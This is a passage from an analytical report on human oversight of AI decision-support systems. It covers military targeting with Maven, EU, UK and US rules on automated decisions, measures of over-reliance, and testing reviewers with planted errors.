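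If the software rewrote the record automatically, its errors would spread to everyone who uses the database. It would be safer for any credible flag that a site may be civilian to place a hold on the site in every system that reads the official record. Only a named analyst could lift the hold, after entering the new evidence in the database. This would take a few minutes for each flagged site, and it would work only once the systems had the links they lacked in 2019.

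### The military case for speed

Commanders want faster targeting because some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, can fire and drive away within minutes. If the decision to strike a launcher is slow, the people it is aimed at may die. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* presents Maven as an answer to long-standing problems that kept the Pentagon from striking the right targets quickly enough. In March, Cooper said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

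The earlier formula weighs the harm from a wrong strike against the harm from delay, so this argument is stronger when delay would do more harm. For a site that would still be there an hour later, the threshold for attacking was 91%. For a launcher about to fire on a city, delay might do as much harm as a wrong strike, which would lower the threshold to 50%. An unchecked flag with a 69% chance of being right would then be enough. The formula is not the legal test, and a commander still has to do whatever checking is feasible. But it explains why a rule suited to launchers is dangerous when applied to buildings, where waiting to check does less harm.

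Planners also have a reason to launch missiles at many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can move people and equipment out of them. Launching together doesn't require rushing verification, because planners can do most of it beforehand and then check for recent changes.

A 2019 attack in Syria shows how hard it can be to verify a moving target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

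If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was inside. With troops about 300 metres away, the commander had little time to find out. The commander needed a different kind of evidence within minutes, such as where the vehicle had come from, and a better detector would not have provided it.

Software has since given people more of these judgements to make. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. At half an hour each, 5,000 checks a day would take 2,500 hours of work and more than 300 reviewers. A Pentagon memo from March, described in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to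 Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), nevertheless called for quicker AI-enabled decisions and gave the system stable long-term funding.

It is doubtful that the speed of the strikes has brought military success. According to O'Connor, the United States and Israel had struck 13,000 targets after a month. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower campaign might have gone no better, so the outcome is weak evidence against speed itself, but it does undercut the claim that the extra strikes were worth a higher risk of error.

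### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Palantir argues that its technology is also critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi, working with the monitoring group Airwars, looked for evidence of this in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of that date.

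| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

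Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. But shortly before its introduction, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, and lower-ranking officers could approve attacks. Either of these rule changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

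The same problem limits Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The statement is accurate, but looser rules could have cancelled out a modest benefit, leaving no sign of it in these figures. The figures are evidence against a protective effect large enough to outweigh everything else that changed, but they can't be used to distinguish a small benefit from a small harm.

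A fairer test would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, in the same area and under the same rules. The Pentagon would have to record which strikes used AI. When Airwars and The Independent asked about one deadly strike, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

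## How laws and official guidance word the requirements

Outside the law of armed conflict, three bodies of law come closest to the two requirements. The EU's AI Act mostly sets rules for developers on how to build systems that people can oversee. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK applies to organisations that let software make decisions about people. In the United States, developers of medical software can avoid regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations.

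These laws do not cover the commander in the tank example. The AI Act, for instance, excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Only Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and the ICRC's non-binding recommendations apply to that case.

### What the AI Act asks of developers and users

The AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for decisions about credit, hiring, policing and border control. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the design must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

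- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A system could meet this whole list, or follow the ICRC's recommendation to developers, and still leave the user with nothing to check an output against.

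Making users aware of automation bias is also weak protection against it, since even training only partly helped Skitka's students. A developer might try to satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning in the manual, which would probably help less than training.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". A generous reading of "support" could include enough colleagues and time, but the article mentions neither.

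None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, such as lifts.

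### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The Act's most specific checking rule, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

If "separately" means that neither person sees the other's answer first, the rule protects the second reviewer from anchoring. But both may compare the same two photos, as Detroit's examiners do. If half of all false matches were lookalikes that fooled every reviewer, and each reviewer wrongly confirmed a fifth of the rest, one reviewer would confirm 60% of the false matches, and two reviewers would both confirm 52%. If their errors were independent, they would both confirm 36%.

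The rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where two reviewers would be "disproportionate" under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

When police use facial recognition to search recorded footage, Article 26 of the EU AI Act forbids them to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They therefore can't arrest someone on a match alone. It is less clear whether a match plus a photo lineup would be enough, which Detroit's rules say it is not.

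### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision or the law authorises it.

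Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that Article 22's conditions can also cover a decision that someone merely "rubber-stamped". It discusses a post in which the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, summarised its own advice and that of its EU counterparts. Under that advice, reviewers must weigh up the system's recommendation, must not "routinely" apply it, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. Cigna's batch sign-offs, as a former doctor there described them, would presumably not meet these requirements.

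In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a score that one company produces and another acts on. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise be unable to get their score explained, because the bank could not explain it and the agency would not have to.

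Under the ruling, a developer cannot always avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to someone else. But the developer's legal position depends on how customers behave, and the ruling sets no numerical threshold for excessive reliance. It also does not require customers to consult independent data.

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair. Uber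 plans to appeal. The case shows that regulators will punish a missing review, but it gives little guidance on how thorough a review has to be.

### What the UK counts as meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, describes a shift, in effect since 5 February 2026, from generally banning such decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

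An organisation can now either have people review each decision properly, or automate the decision and give those affected an explanation, a chance to respond, a human review on request and a way to contest the result.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new law in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) covers reviewers' authority, information and time:

- Reviewers should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's limits.
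- They should take into account the data and factors behind the decision.
- They must act before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. The draft sets no minimum time per case.

The information a human reviewer considers can come entirely from the system. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the system's data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. If the clock was ten minutes fast, the times the manager reviewed would be wrong too. Asking the employee or checking the door-entry log could reveal the fault, but the manager in the example isn't required to do either.

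The draft is stricter about coverage. People should apply the criteria to every decision, and occasional spot checks are not enough. If the six reviewers in the earlier example fully check 96 of 1,000 cases a day, the other 904 decisions count as solely automated. The organisation would have to provide the safeguards for those 904 people or increase the number of reviewers to 63.

Employers often mistake automated decisions for human ones, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on automated recruitment tools. Most employers said that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score reads the "green" applications but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated even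 though the manager clicked the button, so the same hiring round can include both human and automated decisions.

People who challenge an automated decision may get a better check than a routine review provides. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to give the reviewer the original data and to have them consider any new evidence from the person affected. A suspended driver, for instance, could supply a dashcam recording that is independent of the company's data. But this check happens only after the decision, and only if the person asks for it. The organisation normally has one month to respond, which limits the person's wait but does not guarantee the reviewer any time to deliberate.

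All of this could still change. The overview page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the ICO intends the guidance to inform a statutory code. In November, the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

### Medical software that a clinician can review

American law makes the possibility of review part of the definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from that definition if it meets four criteria:

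1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", instead of relying primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these tests is a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to clear or approve it before sale. An AI that reads mammograms is always a device, even if a radiologist can easily check its output.

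FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) uses "independently" to describe the clinician, not the data. It advises developers to explain in plain language what information the software needs, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values for each patient. A doctor could then notice a missing blood test, but if the record contains another patient's plausible result, the basis of the recommendation will look sound even though it is wrong.

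According to a footnote, software that warns about drug interactions should link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the drug labels on the DailyMed website. This comes closer to a cross-check, because a doctor who opens the link can find out whether the software's own copy is outdated.

The FDA addresses the need for time to deliberate by refusing the exemption to software for urgent decisions. Under its 2022 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, such software failed the third criterion because the FDA considered that it directed clinicians' judgement instead of supporting it. It also failed the fourth because a clinician was "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the recommendation.

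In January 2026 the FDA dropped the first reason and kept the second. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the overall approach is unchanged, and notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as "time critical".

The revision did relax the rule on software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions cannot benefit, because it fails the fourth criterion. At the FDA town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave the example of a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood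 pressure and a blood test. This program would escape enforcement, but a version that predicted an event in the next 24 hours would not.

When the user has no time to check the output, the FDA keeps the power to check the software itself. That makes sense for design faults, which testing can reveal before sale, but it doesn't address wrong entries in the patient record when the software is used.

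The FDA justifies the rule partly by asserting that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper. The evidence for this claim is mixed, but the rule does not depend on it, because clinicians need time to finish a review whether or not urgency increases the bias.

The exemption also depends on how the developer intends the software to be used, which may differ from how a hospital uses it. A developer could design software for unhurried consultations, and a hospital could then give its doctors two minutes per patient. The fourth criterion does not require the hospital to give them more time.

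### The rules side by side

| Rule | Must a second source be independent? | Must users get time? | Who must show compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No second source required | Not mentioned | Mainly the developer, before sale |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people verify separately, but may use the same image | Not mentioned | Developer for the design, user organisation for the checks |
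| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No | No minimum | The organisation responsible for the decision |
| UK law and ICO draft | No, but reviewers should consider new evidence when someone challenges a decision | Review must precede the decision's effect; no minimum | The organisation, which should keep records |
| US medical software | No; clinicians must be able to review the basis | No minimum, but urgent uses lose the exemption | The developer claiming the exemption |

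Detroit's police settlement is much more specific about independence than any of these. It could name acceptable kinds of evidence because it covers one tool and one kind of decision.

Compliance is difficult to prove in every row of the table. Under the AI Act, most developers of listed high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. An inspector can test in a minute whether a stop button works, but whether a user "remains aware" of automation bias varies by person and from day to day. Ordinary compliance tests cannot easily assess such requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The FDA says only that developers of medical software may "in some cases" need usability testing.

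The ICO's request for records is more practical. A log of which documents a manager opened, and for how long, could show that the manager only glanced at a candidate marked "red".

### Responsibility without the means to check

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies require. Green thinks the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

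Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments in earlier sections support much of Green's criticism. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County are a counterexample, apparently because they had records, time and experience to draw on. The criticism is therefore strongest against rules that rely on people to oversee a system without giving them these resources, and Article 14 does little to ensure that overseers have enough time.

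Who would be blamed is less certain. The AI Act's fines fall mainly on organisations, and the Dutch authority fined Uber, not its staff. But *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter after an accident. An employer whose manual warned about automation bias could cite that warning against a reviewer who had three minutes per case. The warning would help the employer less if the law also required employers to record how long a proper check takes.

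### The case for flexible wording

Regulators have good reasons to avoid fixed numbers. Article 14 applies to exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and ten minutes per case would be excessive for some decisions and far too short for others. Even a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, accepts that a law covering so many fields has to be open to interpretation. It objects that the Act ignores known problems, such as people's tendency to watch a system less carefully the more accurate it is.

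A reviewer could also easily meet a fixed minimum review time by leaving a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Flexible rules allow for better designs, too. The FDA lets developers use any method that enables clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation, so it doesn't have to rewrite its guidance for each new kind of display.

Vague wording also causes problems. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports uncertainty about the law's scope and safeguards, and inconsistent practice on human involvement. Vagueness may lead careful organisations to pay for reviews that the law doesn't require, and may let careless ones count a click of approval as a review.

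A rule can require organisations to work out how much time a task needs without setting the number of minutes itself, as American nuclear regulators do for manual actions during a fire. A similar rule for decision-support systems could require each organisation to name the independent source it uses to check outputs, explain which errors the system and that source might share, measure how long a realistic check takes, and limit caseloads to allow that time. The UK government could introduce part of this without a new act of Parliament, because Article 22D of the UK GDPR lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

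## Testing whether users catch the machine's errors

Users might still approve wrong outputs even if an organisation names an independent source, measures how long a check takes and limits caseloads to match. To find out, the organisation has to count how many wrong outputs users accept and how many right ones they reject. The 95% acceptance rate reported for VioGén doesn't measure either.

### Why agreement rates prove little

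Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 950 of them right, and its users accept 950. If they accept every right output and reject the 50 wrong ones, 95% agreement is a perfect result. But a much weaker team could have the same agreement rate:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Rejected | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Two other rates describe this team better:

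over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs = 30 / 50 = 60%

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs = 30 / 950 = 3.2%

The team catches 40% of the errors, which is far better than chance. Users who rejected 50 outputs at random would catch only two or three. But if these are yes-or-no decisions, every rejection reverses the output, so the team is right in 940 cases, compared with 950 for the system alone.

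Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the AI was right.

Even the measures that take this into account differ so much that the same behaviour can produce very different results. Suppose someone answers 200 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answers and can then change their own. The AI is wrong on 40 questions. On 25 of those the person starts out right, but switches to the AI's wrong answer 10 times. On the other 15 the person has made the same mistake and keeps it. On another 75 questions the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, so the two disagree 100 times in all. The person's over-reliance could then be:

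- 63%, the share of the AI's 40 wrong answers that the person ends up giving
- 40%, the share of the 25 right first answers contradicted by the AI that the person gives up
- 10%, the 10 harmful switches as a share of all 100 disagreements, which is a formula that Raees and Papangelis list

An organisation needs the first figure to find out how many errors get through, while a designer needs the second to find out how many mistakes the AI caused.

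### Planning a test with seeded errors

In live work, people may learn which outputs were wrong only much later, if at all. A test can avoid this problem by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real ones.

The participants should be the people who will use the system. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed relied on lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about a third only simulated the AI. Such studies can show whether people accept fewer wrong answers with one display than another when all the evidence is on the screen, but not whether a detective will phone an alibi witness or an analyst will still open the second source after six months in the job.

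The test should also reproduce the normal caseload, deadlines and error rate. The AI was wrong in a fifth of cases in the maze experiment and half of cases in the Theta experiment, while a working system may be wrong in 5% of cases or fewer. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that people detect fewer targets when targets are rare. Users may therefore catch a larger share of errors in laboratory studies than they would at work.

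Testers should seed the kinds of errors that people expect in use, such as a misread image or an outdated record in a targeting system. Some errors should be visible only in the second source, since otherwise the test measures only how carefully people read the screen. Some should carry a high confidence score. The test should also include cases where the second source is wrong and the system is right, or users could get a perfect score by always believing the second source.

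To find out whether a design feature helps, the organisation should randomly assign some users to work without it on the same kinds of cases. A third group could get the simple pop-up that Hullman proposes as a baseline. The organisation should also record how the system performs with nobody reviewing its outputs.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the users without the feature catch 60% of seeded errors and those with it catch 80%. A standard formula gives the number of errors that each group has to face for a test to detect this difference:

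n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 errors per group. With only 20 per group, the test would miss a real difference of this size about 70% of the time.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but the same careless user will miss several errors. The earlier correction for AI models that make similar mistakes also applies to people. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, ten seeded errors shown to that person give about as much information as 5.3 independent ones. Each group then needs about 16 users who each see ten errors.

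Such a test takes a long time if errors are as rare as in real work. If one output in 20 is wrong, a user has to review 200 cases to see ten errors. At 30 minutes per check, that takes 100 hours per user, or 3,200 hours for both groups. Making one output in five wrong would cut the time by three-quarters, but users who keep finding errors will probably become more suspicious. An organisation that cannot spare the time could insert a few errors into ordinary work over several months.

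### What logs of users' behaviour can add

Records of which sources users opened, and for how long, help explain why they caught or missed errors. A user who rejects a wrong output without opening the second source may have guessed correctly. If a user opens the second source and still accepts the output, they may have found the source confusing, which the designer can fix.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible mistakes in a chatbot's answers while 77 people, recruited at two universities, solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting and switches to other windows. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task description, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot. Some hesitated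 over a wrong answer and asked the chatbot about it but still accepted it, so counting these questions as checks would have made those users look more careful than they were.

Measures based on whether a user accepts or rejects a single output also work poorly for long chatbot exchanges, because the user may hand over one step and do the next alone. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much of the work people hand over. They record someone's work as a sequence of n steps. A language model then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would need without AI, giving m steps in total. The offloading score is (m − n) / m. If someone takes 12 steps to finish a task that would have taken 20 without AI, the score is 0.4.

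In a test of the score, 40 freelance programmers had either one hour or four to build a web application. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four. The share of code written by AI and the programmers' own ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the share of steps that involved AI at all, a much simpler measure, did differ (16.4% against 9.7%), so estimating the missing steps may not add much.

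A high offloading score is not evidence of over-reliance. Eleven of the programmers had moderate to high scores but still understood their code well, and five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. The score could show that analysts now skip steps they used to do themselves. Their employer would still have to plant errors in the machine's output to learn whether the analysts miss more of them as a result.

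### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted tests in security screeners' live work for more than twenty years. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to report it, and the screen then shows that it was a test. Screeners search for threats themselves rather than check a machine's verdict, but they face a similar difficulty because real threats hardly ever appear.

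The method, called threat image projection, is also meant to improve screeners' performance. Screeners see threats more often and learn immediately whether they caught one, feedback they seldom get from real bags. This complicates the measurement, since they might do worse if the airport turned the images off.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threat images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The detection rate for real threats is probably lower than for planted ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse or a threat seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82%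 of the others.

Screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was in a bag. An organisation that seeds errors into a decision-support system could likewise ask experienced users which ones look fake.

GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report on the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes how such a programme can deteriorate. Airports were supposed to send their results to a national database every month, but nearly 14% sent none in the 2013 fiscal year. The TSA said this happened because staff had turned off the planted images on some new X-ray machines due to software problems, and because some older machines could not upload results automatically. It had no process for identifying airports that had not reported.

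The TSA also sent people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. Local staff ran most of these tests, but in the 2015 fiscal year the TSA hired a contractor to run similar tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The gap between local and contractor results narrowed after the TSA shared the contractor's findings with airport managers. A manager whose own team is being tested on catching a machine's errors has similar reasons to choose easy errors or warn the team, so an outsider should choose and plant the errors.

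### When a planted error escapes

On 19 April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw a test image of a bomb, but the message identifying it as a test did not appear. The screener and a supervisor searched the bags on the belt and found nothing, so officials closed the checkpoint. The closure lasted about two hours and affected at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*. Baseline, a technology magazine, reports that Delta Air Lines put its losses at $1.3 million. In November 2004 a test image of a hand grenade had led to the evacuation of Chicago's Midway Airport. The TSA blamed that incident on staff who had not properly logged out of a training session, much like the 1979 accident with NORAD's training tape.

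The Atlanta screener reacted correctly to the test, and the harm came from a false alarm. With decision-support systems, the greater danger is that a user accepts the seeded error, because the next step could be an arrest or an air strike. The software therefore has to stop a seeded case before anyone can act on it, whatever the user decides. That protection can fail, just as the message in Atlanta did, so armed forces and police should seed errors only in exercises or closed cases. An insurer can more safely seed errors in live claims if it holds payments and refusals until a second program has removed the seeded claims.

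Testers also need a separate copy of the data for seeded errors. If a tester changes a school to a barracks in the live database and forgets to change it back, the test has created the kind of error it was meant to detect. Users might also dismiss a real warning as another test, so they must treat every case as real until the software confirms that it is a test.

Testing also takes time from real cases. Ten seeded errors a day, at 30 minutes each, would use five of the 48 hours that the six reviewers have between them.

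### When the machine is better than its reviewers

So far the test has assumed that catching more errors is an improvement. But in a yes-or-no decision, review raises accuracy only if

r < e × c / (1 − e)

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and r is the share of right outputs that they reject. The table shows the limit on r for reviewers who catch 80% of errors.

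| System's accuracy | Right outputs that reviewers can reject before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% |

As systems improve, even careful reviewers will find it hard to stay under the limit for rejecting correct outputs. The limit is looser when accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one. If it does ten times as much harm, reviewers of a 99% accurate system can reject up to 8% of its correct outputs and still reduce the total harm.

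Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

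The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one study, which used the same set-up for both, illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
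| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. As in the same team's smaller 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss therefore seemed to be fading, but the larger update does not support that.

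Only 171 of those results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason to test a system on its real users. The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People answered 55.5% of the study's questions correctly on their own. Working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, raised their performance by about 24 percentage points on average. They did better than GPT-4o did alone, and improved even on questions it could not solve. But today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so on many tasks a person now has less to add.

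*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The paper attributes this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own judgement. Assuming independence makes agreement between the radiologist and the AI look like stronger evidence than it is.

### What a better machine may not know

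The objection is strongest in the hotel-review task, because the person and the AI read the same text and the AI was better at judging it. But a person with independent data can improve the system's decisions, even if that data is much less accurate than the system, as long as they use it in the right cases.

In the example of 1,000 sites, the system classifies 90% correctly. The crude independent check confirms 80% of military sites and 30% of civilian ones, so by itself it would classify only 72% correctly. But if an analyst uses the check to review the system's 260 flags and follows it whenever the two disagree, the share of those sites classified correctly rises from 69% to 77%, and accuracy over all 1,000 sites rises from 90% to 92%.

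If the analyst also follows the check on the 740 sites that the system did not flag, accuracy collapses to 72%. The system is right about 720 of those sites, and the check would wrongly call 216 of them military. Counting all errors equally, a user should override an output only when

likelihood ratio of the contrary evidence > odds that the output is right

The odds that a flag is right are 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1. The crude check returns "civilian" for 70% of civilian sites and 20% of military ones. That result is 3.5 times as likely at a civilian site, which is enough to justify overriding a flag. For an unflagged site, the odds that the system is right are 36 to 1. A "military" result from the crude check is only 2.7 times as likely at a military site, which is far too weak to justify overriding the system.

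Overruling a more accurate system therefore requires stronger evidence. If 99% of flags were right, the odds in favour of a flag would be 99 to 1, and they would still be about 28 to 1 after a contrary report from the crude check. A clear live view of children in a playground would be strong enough evidence to overrule the flag, because it is hundreds of times more likely at a school than at a barracks. The 99% is also an average, mostly over sites with accurate records, so it no longer applies to a particular flag once an analyst learns that the record behind it is seven years old.

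*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model and seven clinical datasets. A person and a machine together can outperform either alone only if each corrects some of the other's errors. The paper also emphasises that they need to err in different cases, which is harder to arrange when the AI is very strong.

Sometimes the drone's view should go to the model too, especially if the model reads images better than the commander does. The person's only advantage is then information the model still lacks, such as what a patient says when a doctor asks one more question, or what a neighbour tells police about an alibi. But a combined system can also hide a conflict between its sources inside a single score, and a new fault in it could affect how it reads all of them. When a decision can't be reversed, there is a good case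 for keeping one source out of the model as a check.

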